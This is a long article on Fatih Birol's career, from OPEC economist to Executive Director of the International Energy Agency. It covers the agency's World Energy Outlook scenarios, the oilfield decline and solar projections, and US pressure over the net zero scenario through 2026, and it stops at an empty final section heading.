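# Fatih Birol: from OPEC economist to head of the International Energy Agency

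## How did Fatih Birol get from engineering in Istanbul to OPEC and the International Energy Agency?

Fatih Birol is a Turkish energy economist and the Executive Director of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris that works to protect the energy supply of its members, mostly oil-buying countries, and publishes energy data and projections. He has led the agency since 1 September 2015, twenty years after he joined its staff. He began his career in Vienna at the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), a group of oil producers.

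### OPEC and the IEA

Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded OPEC in 1960 to coordinate their oil policies and protect their export income. By the early 1970s the group produced half the world's oil, according to a short history of the IEA on OurEnergyPolicy (2015). In 1973 Arab producers, acting through the Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries rather than OPEC, stopped shipments to the United States and other supporters of Israel. Prices rose to historic levels and importing countries ran short of fuel.

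The importers responded with an organisation of their own, the IEA. *Plainly bureaucratic*, Max Bearak's November 2025 New York Times profile of Birol, reprinted in Malaysia's Sunday Star, credits Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, with creating it. Governments signed the founding agreement on 18 November 1974. The IEA now lists seventeen founding members, including Türkiye. OurEnergyPolicy's history lists sixteen, probably because it leaves out Norway, which joined under a separate agreement. France, the host country, did not join until 1992.

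The IEA's founders wanted reliable access to ample supplies of oil and a permanent ability to respond when those supplies failed. Both aims depend on stored oil, so each member must hold stocks of crude or refined products equal to at least 90 days of its net imports in the previous year. A country with net imports of one million barrels a day must therefore hold 90 million barrels. Canada, Mexico and Norway are net exporters, so they have no minimum to meet. The other members choose how to comply, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*. The United States keeps government stocks, Germany has a dedicated agency hold them, and Türkiye requires oil companies to hold a minimum.

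When a disruption threatens, the IEA's staff estimate how much supply the market has lost, how much oil companies have in commercial storage and how much more producers could pump at short notice. They ask OPEC and its larger members about that last figure, so the two organisations are less opposed than their origins suggest. If the loss looks large enough, IEA members can agree on an emergency stock release, a coordinated sale from their reserves, with each contributing in proportion to its share of their total oil consumption. The agency expects consultation among members to take a couple of days. It describes the system as a remedy for short-term shortages, not a way to manage prices. Members have used it six times: before the Gulf War in 1991, after hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, during the Libyan civil war in 2011, twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in March 2026 during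 the conflict in the Middle East.

Besides holding oil stocks, a country seeking membership must already belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies within whose framework the IEA operates. According to the IEA's *Membership*, it also needs a programme that could cut national oil consumption by up to 10 per cent, laws to carry out the emergency measures at home, and the power to make oil companies report information. Thirty-two countries are members, and six more are seeking to join.

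The OECD requirement excludes China and India, two of the largest energy consumers. Since 2015 the agency has offered such countries a looser status as association countries. They have no vote, but they may attend certain meetings, get priority access to training, and work with the agency on statistics, policy analysis and emergency reserves. The IEA's *Association countries* describes this as an evolving relationship. The IEA's history page lists fourteen association countries, including Viet Nam, which joined in 2026, while its membership page still lists thirteen. Journalists sometimes confuse the two categories. Bearak calls India and Brazil new members, but both are association countries, though Brazil is one of the six candidates for full membership.

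The Governing Board, made up of the members' energy ministers or their senior representatives, has authority over all this. Ministers meet every two years to set the general direction, and officials meet at least quarterly to decide how to carry it out. The board approves the agency's work programme and budget for two years at a time, makes the final decision on new members and appoints the Executive Director for a four-year term. Its decisions bind member countries under international law. According to the IEA's *Structure*, a weighted majority is enough for the work programme, procedural questions and recommendations, but activating the emergency measures in the founding treaty takes unanimity. In practice the board usually looks for consensus. The Executive Director therefore needs the continued support of a few dozen governments that may disagree about energy.

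### Engineering, film and economics

Birol was born in Ankara in 1958 and studied power engineering, the branch of electrical engineering concerned with generating and delivering electricity, at Istanbul Technical University. His father, a military doctor, had wanted him to study medicine. In an interview with Türkiye's state-run Anadolu Agency, on which Daily Sabah's *Fatih Birol* (2026) is based, Birol described himself as "almost average" at university. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Fatih Birol’s Helicopter View* reports that when he visited the University of Pennsylvania in 2016 to collect a prize, he recalled a professor in Istanbul who taught him that electricity was the "life blood of economic and social life".

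Birol wanted to be a film director. He made short films and worked as an assistant director, and he told the Australian Financial Review (*The world's wiliest climate warrior?*, 2024) that his early work won prizes in Türkiye. He told Bearak that only one of the films survives. The surviving film, *A Lyrical Love Murder*, is 18 minutes long, shot on 8mm, and has no dialogue, only Tchaikovsky's Sixth Symphony. He moved to Vienna to attend the Film Academy there.

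Birol told the Australian Financial Review that he left film because the course disappointed him and because, with a child to support, he had to think about money. The other two profiles mention only the money. The profiles also differ on how he supported himself. Daily Sabah says he shovelled snow and took manual jobs until a scholarship from the Austrian government redirected him to energy economics. The Australian Financial Review doesn't mention the scholarship, and says he studied for his doctorate by day and worked in a fruit and vegetable market by night. Bearak also mentions the market job, as a sideline to his studies.

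These accounts can all be true. A scholarship may have covered fees and part of his living costs and still left a family short of money, and Birol may have picked different details for different interviewers when looking back over forty years. But the accounts differ in emphasis, on whether he went from film student to energy economist on his own earnings or with substantial help from the Austrian state. All three profiles draw on interviews with Birol, so none is an independent check on the others.

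Birol holds a master's degree and a doctorate in energy economics from the Technical University of Vienna. Successive IEA biographies, including the 2016 version, *Dr. Fatih Birol*, list both degrees. Neither those biographies nor the newspaper profiles give the subject of his dissertation or the year of his doctorate, and a general web search did not find them either. The thesis would be the earliest evidence of what he worked on and how.

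Birol told the Australian Financial Review that he chose energy economics over a return to engineering because it was "more comprehensive" and took in climate change, social life and poverty. He also remembered learning at a lecture that most of the emissions behind climate change come from the energy sector, and said he had tried all his life to draw attention to the problem. By the time he gave this account, he was the public face of an agency campaigning for net zero emissions, and people in that position tend to find early signs of their later convictions. His account may well be accurate, but his next employer was OPEC, an organisation of oil producers.

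### Six years at OPEC

Birol worked at OPEC in Vienna for six years, according to the IEA's undated biography *Dr Fatih Birol*. He left in 1995, so he must have started around 1989, which fits the Kleinman Center's statement that he began his career there in the 1980s. The IEA's 2016 biography describes his job there as "oil market analyst", the Australian Financial Review as "economic modeller" and Bearak as "number cruncher". All three terms refer to a staff economist at the secretariat who worked with data, and there is no sign that he took part in negotiations between member governments over production.

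Two papers from 1995 give a better idea of the economics he was doing at the time. Both concern the finances of oil exporters, but their published abstracts do not give his employer, so they may or may not have been OPEC work. *Forecasting Algerian oil export revenues in a deregulated market* (Ferrouhki and Birol, 1995) examined fuel subsidies in Algeria, where the state sold petrol and other oil products at home for much less than they cost to supply. Cheap fuel encouraged people to burn more of it, which left less oil to sell abroad at the world price. The paper estimated how oil demand behaved in each sector of the economy, then projected how much oil would be left for export if the government kept the subsidies and if it phased them out. In these projections, ending the subsidies brought the country additional revenue.

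In a companion study, *Economic impact of subsidy phase-out in oil exporting developing countries*, Birol, Aeagha and Ferroukhi (1995) applied the same kind of econometrics to three OPEC members, Algeria, Iran and Nigeria, and found that the choice of deregulation policy had substantial effects.

Birol would use the Algerian paper's method for much of his career. Each of the paper's two paths was a scenario rather than an ordinary forecast, projecting what would follow if a stated assumption held. The useful result was the difference between the two. The paper also advised higher domestic fuel prices, which would earn an exporter more money and reduce wasteful consumption. An energy-saving agency in Paris could make that argument as readily as an oil producer in Vienna.

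### A 13-month contract

In 1995 Birol left a well-paid, permanent post at OPEC for a 13-month contract at the IEA. The contract's length and the comparison between the two jobs come from Birol's interview for the Daily Sabah profile; the IEA's biographies record only that he joined that year. He had come to find OPEC narrow, and explained, "I wanted to work on global issues, especially those affecting developing countries."

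"Global" is probably the important word in this reason. An OPEC analyst studied the market for one commodity from the sellers' point of view, whereas the IEA's projections covered every fuel and region. The reason is otherwise slightly odd, because several OPEC members were developing countries, and he had just published on three of them, while the IEA was an association of industrialised oil importers. He also had a private reason, which makes it easier to understand why he would give up security for a year's work. He was in love with a woman in Paris, and told the Australian Financial Review that he had "followed my heart".

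According to Daily Sabah, the IEA was electing an Executive Director when Birol arrived in 1995, and he wondered why he should not hold the post himself one day. But the agency's list of past directors shows Robert Priddle of the United Kingdom in office from 1994 to 2003. Either Birol was remembering the talk that followed Priddle's appointment or the year is wrong in the retelling.

Sources disagree more about the rank at which he joined the IEA. The agency's current biography, *Fatih Birol*, states that he rose from junior analyst to chief economist, and Bearak also writes that he started in an entry-level job. Some older web pages put him in a top post from the start, including geopolitique.eu's *Fatih Birol was appointed Executive Director of the International Energy Agency*, which lists him as chief economist and director of the agency's economic analysis office "since 1995".

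In January 1997 Birol spoke at a conference of energy economists in New Delhi. The note printed with his talk lists him as Administrator in the Economic Analysis Division, part of the IEA's office for long-term cooperation and policy analysis. That was a staff post inside a division, so he could not already have been chief economist for over a year. The mistake probably arose when someone merged "joined in 1995 and became chief economist" into a single event. The note does not prove that his first title was junior analyst, but it is consistent with him starting in a low-ranking post.

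The talk is also relevant to the reasons he gave for moving. In *Asian Oil Demand*, Birol presented projections for China, East Asia and South Asia, drawn mainly from the 1996 edition of the World Energy Outlook, the agency's main report on long-term supply and demand. He expected those regions to account for 45 per cent of the growth in world energy demand up to 2010, and their oil imports to rise from about 40 to 65 per cent of consumption, with much of the extra oil coming from the Middle East. In a section on carbon dioxide, he projected that China's emissions would more than double by 2010. He also returned to the subject of his Algerian paper, arguing that many Asian governments encouraged waste by holding fuel prices below cost.

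Within two years of leaving Vienna, Birol was working on developing countries and writing about their emissions, which lends some support to the motives he described decades later. His argument about subsidies had barely changed, but in the Algerian study he had asked how much more oil an exporter could sell, and in New Delhi he was asking how much more Asia would have to buy, and from whom.

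## What did Birol do as the IEA's chief economist?

Birol started at the IEA on its modelling team, according to the Australian Financial Review, and much of his work over the next twenty years was on the World Energy Outlook.

Birol rose quickly, from an administrator in the Economic Analysis Division in January 1997 to its head by 1999. The preface to the IEA's *Looking at Energy Subsidies* (1999), a special edition of the World Energy Outlook, lists him as head of the division and as an author, alongside his colleague Jan Horst Keppler. The credits of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2000* (2000) state that he designed and managed the whole study. He was therefore in charge of the Outlook by 2000 at the latest, five years after he came to Paris on a 13-month contract.

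Birol probably became chief economist between 2004 and 2007. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2004* (2004) still credits him only as head of the division, but he signed the slides of *World Energy Outlook 2007* (2007) as chief economist. An undated biography from the Global Relations Forum, a Turkish association, gives him both titles at once, so he may have been promoted earlier. By 2008 he also directed an Office of the Chief Economist. When the Governing Board chose him as Executive Director in February 2015, he was chief economist and director of global energy economics, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Birol named to IEA executive director post* (2015). He also chaired the Energy Business Council, a forum he had founded for energy companies and policymakers.

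### From assumptions to projections

Each Outlook starts from assumptions. For the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2008*, Birol's team assumed that world population would grow from 6.5 billion in 2006 to 8.2 billion in 2030 and that the world economy would grow by 3.3 per cent a year. They assumed an oil price of $100 a barrel until 2015, rising to just over $120 by 2030, in 2007 dollars. They also assumed governments would carry out the energy policies adopted by mid-2008 and add no new ones.

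The team then ran these assumptions through the World Energy Model, a large computer simulation that the agency has used since 1993, according to the IEA's *WEM Documentation WEO2020* (2020). One part of the model estimates demand for each fuel in each region, and others cover power generation, refining, fuel supply, investment and carbon dioxide emissions. In the 2008 results, world energy demand and energy-related carbon dioxide emissions both grew by 45 per cent between 2006 and 2030, with emissions rising from 28 to 41 billion tonnes a year. Supplying that energy would take more than $26 trillion of investment.

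The 2008 model also relied on human judgement partway through. For countries open to private oil companies, it ranked possible projects by profitability and allocated the industry's available cash to the most profitable first. It could not do this for countries closed to foreign investors, such as Saudi Arabia, Iran and Iraq, so the team set investment there by hand, using announced plans and its own view of what was feasible. OPEC's share of world oil production rose from 44 to 51 per cent in the projections, so much of the growth in supply depended on those judgements.

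Small changes in a projection's assumptions can change its results substantially. In his 1997 talk on Asian oil demand, Birol projected that East Asia would use a little over 10 million barrels a day in 2010. He warned that changing assumed economic growth by one percentage point would change the figure by about 2 million barrels a day.

### Why a scenario is not a forecast

Unlike a forecast, a scenario can rest on assumptions that its modellers are sure will not hold. The main projection in the 2008 Outlook, the Reference Scenario, excluded even policies that governments were likely to adopt. The IEA said that this "will not happen". The Reference Scenario was the forerunner of the Current Policies Scenario, which the agency dropped in 2020 and restored in 2025.

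A baseline like this is useful for comparison, as it was in Birol's Algerian paper. In the 2008 edition, the Reference Scenario led to eventual warming of up to 6°C, with energy-related emissions of 41 billion tonnes in 2030. A second scenario, with policies strong enough to limit warming to about 2°C, lowered that figure to 26 billion tonnes. The difference showed how much governments would have to change, and the model could also estimate the cost of closing the gap.

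The IEA developed its alternative scenarios gradually. In the 1998 edition of its *World Energy Outlook*, the central projection continued past trends. The 2000 edition took account of policies that rich countries had enacted to meet their targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and added three alternative cases. A fuller Alternative Policy Scenario followed for OECD countries in 2002 and for the world in 2004. In the foreword to the 2006 edition, the agency described its main projection as a starting point for studying how far the future could be changed.

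Readers have still treated the baseline as a forecast, and the agency's own language gave them reason to. In a 1998 speech, *The Global Energy Outlook in the Post-Kyoto Environment*, the IEA's deputy head, John Ferriter, said that the agency had "no better ways of seeing into the future than anyone else", but later said that its model "predicts" growth of 65 per cent in energy demand. The 2008 Outlook called the Reference Scenario "the course on which we are set", although the agency knew the scenario would not happen. Readers also have a practical reason to use the baseline as a forecast, because a ministry planning a pipeline needs a single set of numbers and the baseline is the most detailed one available.

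In a chapter of the IEA's World Energy Outlook 2000, Birol's team compared its earlier projections of energy demand, and the growth and oil-price assumptions behind them, with later data. Such a comparison can show whether a projection was wrong because of its assumptions or because of how the model used them.

### Bringing Asia into the Outlook

Birol was concerned early on that the IEA paid too little attention to Asia. He told the Australian Financial Review that in about 1996 he got Asian data into reports that had mostly covered the West. His account fits the published record, although it does not show how much of the change was his doing. The agency was modelling China separately by 1998, and in 2000 it added models for India, Russia and Brazil. That year's Outlook had a chapter on China and an in-depth study of India.

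The 1999 subsidy study went much further than his earlier work on Algeria and Asia. The IEA examined eight large countries outside the OECD, including China, India and Indonesia, and found that consumers paid on average about 20 per cent less for energy than it would have cost at market prices. Birol, Keppler and their colleagues estimated that without the subsidies, energy use in the eight countries would have been 13 per cent lower, carbon dioxide emissions 16 per cent lower and economic output almost 1 per cent higher. World emissions would have fallen by 4.6 per cent.

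The study measured the costs of subsidies but not their benefits, so its figures could not settle whether a government should abolish them. It did dispute the common argument that cheap energy helps the poor, because in many developing countries the poorest people had no access to commercial energy at any price and the subsidies went to those who did. The study favoured direct support for poor households and recommended removing subsidies gradually.

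By 2007 the Outlook was focusing on Asia. For that year's edition, according to Birol's slides, the agency worked with two Chinese government bodies and an Indian research institute, brought Chinese and Indian experts onto its staff and used more than fifty reviewers from the two countries. The team projected that China and India would account for more than 40 per cent of the growth in world energy demand, and a year later raised that share to just over half. Birol acknowledged to the Australian Financial Review that "we have missed something about China at least three times", the first being the start of its fossil-fuel boom.

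### People without electricity or clean cooking

Birol's interest in Asia made him more interested in people whom energy statistics often left out. His 1997 projections covered only commercial energy and excluded wood, dung and crop waste, the main fuels of many poor households. Birol acknowledged that this was a serious gap, because these fuels made up about a third of the energy used in developing countries. A family that switches from firewood to bottled gas appears in commercial statistics as new demand, even if it uses no more energy than before.

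The 2008 Outlook included a study of ten oil- and gas-producing countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Two-thirds of their households had no electricity, and three-quarters had no clean cooking fuel and relied on wood or charcoal. The IEA estimated that giving these households a minimal electricity supply and stoves that run on bottled gas would cost about $18 billion by 2030. That was roughly 0.4 per cent of the approximately $4 trillion that the ten governments could expect from oil and gas over the same period. The agency concluded that these countries had "no excuse" for their citizens' energy poverty.

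Nigeria and Angola would receive $3.5 trillion of that revenue, so the average is a poor guide to what the other eight could afford. But even if those eight paid the entire $18 billion, it would take less than 4 per cent of their combined oil and gas income. A stronger objection is that the estimate covers only equipment. Households would still have to buy gas for their new stoves every month, and governments would have to run the power systems they built. The IEA itself thought the main obstacles were weak institutions and poor control of public money.

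Birol traces his concern with poverty to his father, who treated patients for free when they were short of money and sometimes bought their medicine. Birol also worked on the subject outside the agency; the IEA's 2016 biography lists him as a member of the advisory board for Sustainable Energy for All, a United Nations initiative.

### The decline of existing oilfields

The best-known work from his years as chief economist is a study of how fast output from existing oilfields declines. Once a field passes its peak, pressure falls and it produces less oil each year. Companies must replace this lost output before they can increase total supply, so a small error in estimating the decline rate can matter more than a large error in estimating demand.

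For the 2008 Outlook, the IEA assembled production histories for 798 fields, including all 54 "super-giants", which each originally held more than 5 billion barrels of recoverable oil. The 798 fields supplied more than two-thirds of the world's crude oil in 2007. The team found that 580 of them had passed their peak. Output from these 580 had fallen by a production-weighted average of 5.1 per cent a year, and larger fields declined more slowly. The rate was 3.4 per cent a year for super-giants, 6.5 per cent for giant fields and 10.4 per cent for large fields, the smallest of the three classes.

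The world has about 70,000 producing fields, most of them far smaller than those in the sample. The team assumed that fields outside its database declined as fast as the large ones, which raised the worldwide average for fields past their peak to 6.7 per cent. It called this assumption "somewhat optimistic" because smaller fields probably decline faster.

These rates are for fields where companies were still investing, by drilling extra wells or injecting water to keep the oil flowing. The team estimated that without such investment output would have fallen by about 9 per cent a year. Russian output provides a rough check on that estimate. Investment there almost stopped after the Soviet Union collapsed, and output from the 19 largest declining fields fell by nearly 14 per cent a year between 1990 and 1995, although neglected maintenance made the fall worse.

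The agency used these figures to calculate how much new production capacity the world would need by 2030. Fields already producing in 2007 supplied 70 million barrels of crude a day, and the team projected that by 2030 they would supply only 27 million, a loss of 43 million. Demand would meanwhile grow by 21 million. The world would therefore need 64 million barrels a day of new capacity, about six times Saudi Arabia's. The projected loss from existing fields averages about 4 per cent a year, less than the 6.7 per cent headline rate, because some of them had not yet reached their peak.

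The figure of four new Saudi Arabias, which many accounts give, assumes no growth in demand. In *New energy realities*, the IEA's press release for the 2008 edition, Nobuo Tanaka, then Executive Director, said the world would need 45 million barrels a day of new capacity, or roughly four Saudi Arabias, even if demand stayed flat. Birol made the same point to the journalist Alex Forbes. Some reporters then attached the four to the 64 million, as a summary of the press coverage shows in *The IEA World Energy Outlook 2008* by ASPO-USA, an American group concerned with the peak of oil production.

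The projections also specified where the new oil would come from:

| Source of new supply by 2030 | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Fields discovered but not yet developed | 23 |
| Fields not yet discovered | 19 |
| Increase in liquids produced with natural gas | 9 |
| Increase in oil sands and other non-conventional oil | 7 |
| Extra oil from enhanced recovery, such as carbon dioxide injection | 6 |

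Birol's team believed there was enough oil in the ground but doubted that companies and governments would invest quickly enough to produce it. The team warned of a "real risk" of a supply crunch by 2015.

### Were the oil figures too optimistic?

In November 2009 the Guardian reported that an unnamed senior official at the IEA had accused the agency of deliberately playing down a coming oil shortage. The official said the United States had encouraged the agency to understate the decline of existing fields and overstate the chances of finding new ones. The agency rejected the allegation.

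The part about decline is hard to reconcile with the 2008 Outlook, which had emphasized the rate of decline and told governments that the era of cheap oil was over. According to ASPO-USA, OPEC attacked that edition, apparently because it implied that OPEC might not be able to supply enough oil. The study's advisers on oil included a former head of the US government's energy statistics agency and a former secretary general of OPEC, and outside reviewers from oil companies, banks and universities also examined it.

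The charge about new discoveries concerns the 19 million barrels a day in the table above that come from fields nobody had found. The IEA based its discovery estimates on figures from the US Geological Survey, and said so in print. Its estimate of the total resource had also grown. In 1998 Ferriter used a figure of 2.3 trillion barrels of recoverable conventional oil, including oil already produced. Since production in a region tends to peak when about half its oil is gone, he expected world production of conventional oil to peak between 2010 and 2020. By 2008 the agency was using 3.5 trillion barrels, and on its projections the world would reach the halfway point in about 2030. Part of the increase came from counting liquids from natural gas as conventional oil, which the agency had not done in 1998.

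The projected peak did depend on a generous assumption, as the critics had pointed out, but that is not evidence of political pressure, and an anonymous accusation cannot prove it. Later events supported neither side's account of the danger. The crunch feared for 2015 did not come, largely because American companies learned to extract oil from shale on a huge scale, which hardly figured in the 2008 projections.

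### The solar projections

The IEA's record on solar power is worse. Bearak lists the speed of solar growth among the biggest questions the agency has got wrong. In its 2008 Outlook, the IEA projected that solar, wind, geothermal, tidal and wave power together would grow from 1 per cent of the world's electricity in 2006 to 4 per cent in 2030. By 2024, solar supplied about 7 per cent and wind another 8 per cent, according to the energy research group Ember. Together, these two sources had reached nearly four times the share projected for all five in 2030. The main solar projections in later editions were also too low.

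The IEA responds that it modelled existing policy. The Reference Scenario's rules required Birol's team to leave out the many new subsidies and targets for renewable energy that governments introduced after 2008. The same edition's 2°C scenario, which assumed much stronger policies, had renewables, including hydropower, supplying 40 per cent of electricity in 2030. Their actual share in 2024 was about 32 per cent. Yet the agency had doubted whether the changes in that scenario were even technically achievable.

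The answer is fair to give anyone who reads the baseline as a forecast, but it does not explain the whole error. The baseline also assumes how fast solar panels will become cheaper, which depends on technology as well as policy. When their price falls further than the model assumes, people buy more of them even if no laws change. New policies could explain one low projection, but after several, the team had reason to revisit its assumptions about cost and how quickly manufacturers could expand.

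## How has Birol led the IEA since 2015, and what is disputed?

As Executive Director, Birol has expanded the IEA's work and the group of countries involved in it. Since 2020 he has also had to defend how the agency makes its projections.

The Governing Board has chosen Birol three times. In February 2015 it picked him to succeed Maria van der Hoeven, whose four-year term ended that August. Oil & Gas Journal quoted the agency as saying that international organisations rarely choose a head from their own staff. In January 2018 the board unanimously gave him a second term, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Fatih Birol re-elected chief of Int’l Energy Agency*. The board voted unanimously for a third in March 2022, at a ministerial meeting chaired by the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm.

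The IEA's announcement of that vote (2022) gives no dates for the third term. Birol took office on 1 September 2015 and each term lasts four years, so his second term began in September 2019 and his third in September 2023. Bearak also gives 2027 as the end of the third term.

At the end of November 2026, there was no sign of a named successor or a fourth term, and the IEA's leadership page, *We are leading a new era of international energy co-operation*, still listed Birol as its head. The board settled both of his reappointments about a year and a half before the new term began, so a decision is late by that standard. But in 2015 it chose him less than seven months before he started.

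### A wider remit and more countries

Birol planned to bring in the large emerging economies, extend the agency's work on energy security from oil to natural gas and electricity, and make it a centre for clean energy and energy efficiency. The agency has since added renewables and critical minerals, the metals used in batteries and power equipment, to its security work. Bearak reports that it has doubled in size under Birol. At the end of 2024, it set up a centre in Singapore, its first office outside Paris.

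The clean energy work took the IEA into climate diplomacy. Before the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai (COP28), it helped convene talks among energy and climate leaders on how to limit warming to 1.5°C. At the conference, nearly 200 countries agreed to triple the world's renewable power capacity and double the pace of energy efficiency improvements by 2030. The IEA says it "led the calls" for many of these commitments.

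Birol's first official visit as Executive Director was to China, which became one of the IEA's first association countries in 2015. The IEA and China agreed a three-year work programme, and at the Chinese government's invitation the agency drew up a plan for the country to reach carbon neutrality by 2060, according to the IEA's *In rare honour, Executive Director elected as Foreign Academician*.

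The IEA often illustrates this expansion with its share of world energy demand, which rose from about 40 per cent in 2015 to over 70 per cent by January 2018 and is now over 80 per cent. Its current biography of Birol attributes the increase to having "expanded IEA membership to include major emerging countries". That is wrong if membership has its usual meaning. The figure of around 80 per cent that the IEA gave in 2024 was for the "IEA Family", which includes association countries as well as members.

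The country list published with the IEA's *The Current Policies Scenario* (2026) includes Indonesia and South Africa, like China and India, only as association countries. China uses roughly a quarter of the world's energy, so its association accounts for more than half of the 40-point rise. The full members' share is probably no higher than when Birol took over, because energy use has grown much faster in Asia's emerging economies than in the rich countries that make up most of the membership.

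The 80 per cent figure is a fair measure of how many of the world's energy users now share data and discuss policy with the agency, but it overstates the agency's authority because association countries have no vote.

### One scenario out, another in

The main dispute of Birol's tenure is over which scenarios belong in the World Energy Outlook. In 2020 the agency dropped the Current Policies Scenario, which included only policies already in force. The nearest thing to a baseline was then the Stated Policies Scenario, which also includes plans that governments have announced and seem likely to carry out. Earlier editions had carried both scenarios, though Bearak describes the change as replacing the first with the second. Birol said at the time that the change gave a more realistic picture. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) later attributed it to turmoil in energy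 markets and rapid policy changes during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Japanese cars illustrate how the two scenarios differ. In both, new cars meet Japan's 2030 efficiency target of about 4 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres. Under current policies, fuel use then stays at that level. Under stated policies, the agency assumes that Japan will keep tightening its standards, and fuel use falls to about 3 litres by 2050. Similar assumptions across many countries and industries can determine whether projected world oil demand rises or falls.

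In 2021 the British presidency of COP26, that year's climate conference, asked the IEA what limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean for the energy sector. The agency had already presented a net zero scenario in its 2020 Outlook, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA*, an article on the 2025 Outlook. It then published a full report, which worked backwards from net zero emissions in 2050 and set out 400 milestones for getting there.

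Most of the controversy was over one milestone in the report's pathway, under which companies would develop no new oil and gas fields beyond those approved by 2021, and no new coal mines. The oil part follows from the decline in output from existing fields that Birol's team had measured in 2008. If demand falls about as fast as that output, companies do not need new fields, though they must keep investing in existing ones.

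The finding therefore depended on a steep fall in demand, but climate activists turned it into a call for companies to stop opening fields immediately. Birol later said the agency was describing what would eventually happen as the world moved towards net zero, not prescribing a course of action.

He reads the report correctly, but his explanation is less convincing as an account of what the agency was doing in those years. When TIME listed him among its influential people in 2021, Birol told the IEA's press office that he wanted to use whatever influence he had to speed up the clean energy transition and give the world "a fighting chance" of staying within 1.5°C. The campaign for commitments at COP28 was also advocacy.

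But member governments had asked for this work. At their March 2022 meeting, ministers gave the agency a mandate that included leading the energy sector's fight against climate change. Granholm, speaking for both the United States and the meeting, welcomed Birol's reappointment as a step "on the road to a net zero future". The American objections came from a later administration.

### The critics and the scenario's return

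By 2025 the head of OPEC was accusing the IEA of an "anti-oil narrative" and calling its road maps unrealistic. US Republicans accused it of publishing "politicised information to support climate policy advocacy" and threatened to cut its funding. Chris Wright, President Donald Trump's energy secretary, called the agency's projection that fossil fuel demand would soon begin to shrink "nonsensical".

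The National Center for Energy Analytics, an American think tank, made a more technical criticism, which it recalls in *The return of realism in global oil forecasts*. It objected that every projection in the 2024 Outlook assumed countries would achieve their energy transition goals. This goes too far, because the Stated Policies Scenario leaves out goals without firm policies behind them, and the agency does not assume that governments will deliver everything they plan. But the centre was right that a projection was missing. The 2024 edition had none that assumed governments would go no further than their existing laws, although the agency had published one for years.

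The agency restored the Current Policies Scenario in its November 2025 Outlook. In that scenario, fossil fuel use keeps rising for decades, whereas under stated policies oil demand peaks around 2030. The 2025 edition also kept the net zero scenario and added a pathway to universal access to electricity by 2035 and clean cooking by 2040, a subject Birol had worked on since the 1990s. It left out a scenario in which governments meet all their climate pledges on time, because many countries had not yet updated their targets. Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025) quotes the Outlook's assessment that there was "less momentum than before" behind efforts to cut emissions.

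Climate Analytics (2025), a climate research institute, accused Trump of pressing the agency to revive a "zombie scenario" in which the energy transition loses its momentum. The complaint has some basis. In the Current Policies Scenario, the modellers not only hold laws constant but also assume that weak grids, shortages of finance and other obstacles will slow the spread of new technology. The IEA acknowledges that adoption in the scenario therefore tends to be slower than in recent years. The agency's earlier baselines were often too low on solar power, so this assumption needs a strong defence.

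Birol said the agency brought the scenario back after examining the data. The IEA wrote that there was "merit in revisiting" it because the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed had passed. Neither explains why the scenario returned in 2025, about two years after the worst of the energy crisis had ended. The threat to the agency's funding fits the timing better, and Bearak also links the scenario's return to pressure from Washington. The projection is still useful, because readers can now compare a path based on existing law with one that allows for further policy, which they could not do between 2020 and 2024.

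### The American threat to leave

Restoring the scenario did not satisfy Wright, who also wanted the net zero scenario removed. In February 2026, as ministers met in Paris for the IEA's biennial meeting, he threatened to take the United States out of the agency over what he called "climate stuff". Two days later he said his government would use all its pressure to make the agency abandon the net zero agenda "in the next year or so". A Reuters report in Business Standard, *US gives IEA one-year deadline to drop net zero focus* (2026), describes this as a one-year deadline, though Wright's own words were less exact.

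According to the same report, the United States pays about $6 million a year, or 27 per cent, of the agency's $22 million budget. Bearak puts the share at 14 per cent, possibly because he used a larger total that includes voluntary contributions.

European ministers rejected the demand. *Europe defies Trump team over IEA climate fight* (Schonhardt, 2026) reports that Ed Miliband, the British energy secretary, called clean energy "the most secure and affordable" way to meet rising demand, and that Austria's Elisabeth Zehetner said Europe would not be "blackmailed". The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the meeting by video that Europe had chosen an orderly move away from fossil fuels. His finance minister, Roland Lescure, was more conciliatory and said France and the United States had enough in common to keep working together, including on nuclear energy.

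These governments also saw clean energy as a matter of security. Europe had replaced much of its Russian gas with American liquefied gas, and the European Union's energy commissioner had warned about the risks of relying on American gas too. Dutch deputy prime minister Sophie Hermans, who chaired the meeting, said a large majority of countries wanted more domestic clean power and less dependence on imports.

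The meeting still ended without the usual joint declaration. Storrow and Schonhardt (2026), in *A quiet climate retreat at IEA*, found only two mentions of climate change in the summary that the agency issued instead. One was a statement that "a large majority of Ministers" had stressed the energy transition's importance in combating climate change. The agency usually works by consensus, so by referring to a majority it was admitting a split. The Europeans had defended the agency's climate work, but climate change had become much less prominent than in 2022.

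Birol declined to comment on the demand to remove the net zero scenario and said that people around the world regarded the agency's data as reliable. He added, "Being data-driven, being neutral, doesn't mean we don't take sides," and said the agency was on the side of secure, affordable and sustainable energy. All the members could agree to those aims in principle, but they disagreed about what "sustainable" requires and how much weight it should have, which Birol left for the governments to settle.

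Wright repeated the threat in New York in September 2026: "We're either going to reform the IEA or we will leave the IEA." He added that he strongly preferred reform (Offshore Engineer, *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues*, 2026).

Two months later, on 19 November, the agency published World Energy Outlook 2026, which still included the net zero scenario. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, lists it as one of three main scenarios, alongside those for current and stated policies. But the agency has had to revise the scenario to allow more warming, because emissions have not fallen as earlier versions required. In the 2024 edition, warming peaked just below 1.6°C before returning to below 1.5°C by 2100. In the 2026 edition, it reaches 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for decades.

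Birol restored the scenario Washington wanted back but kept the one it wanted removed. In early December 2026 the United States was still a member, with about two months left in the year Wright had allowed.

### Emergency oil in 2022 and 2026

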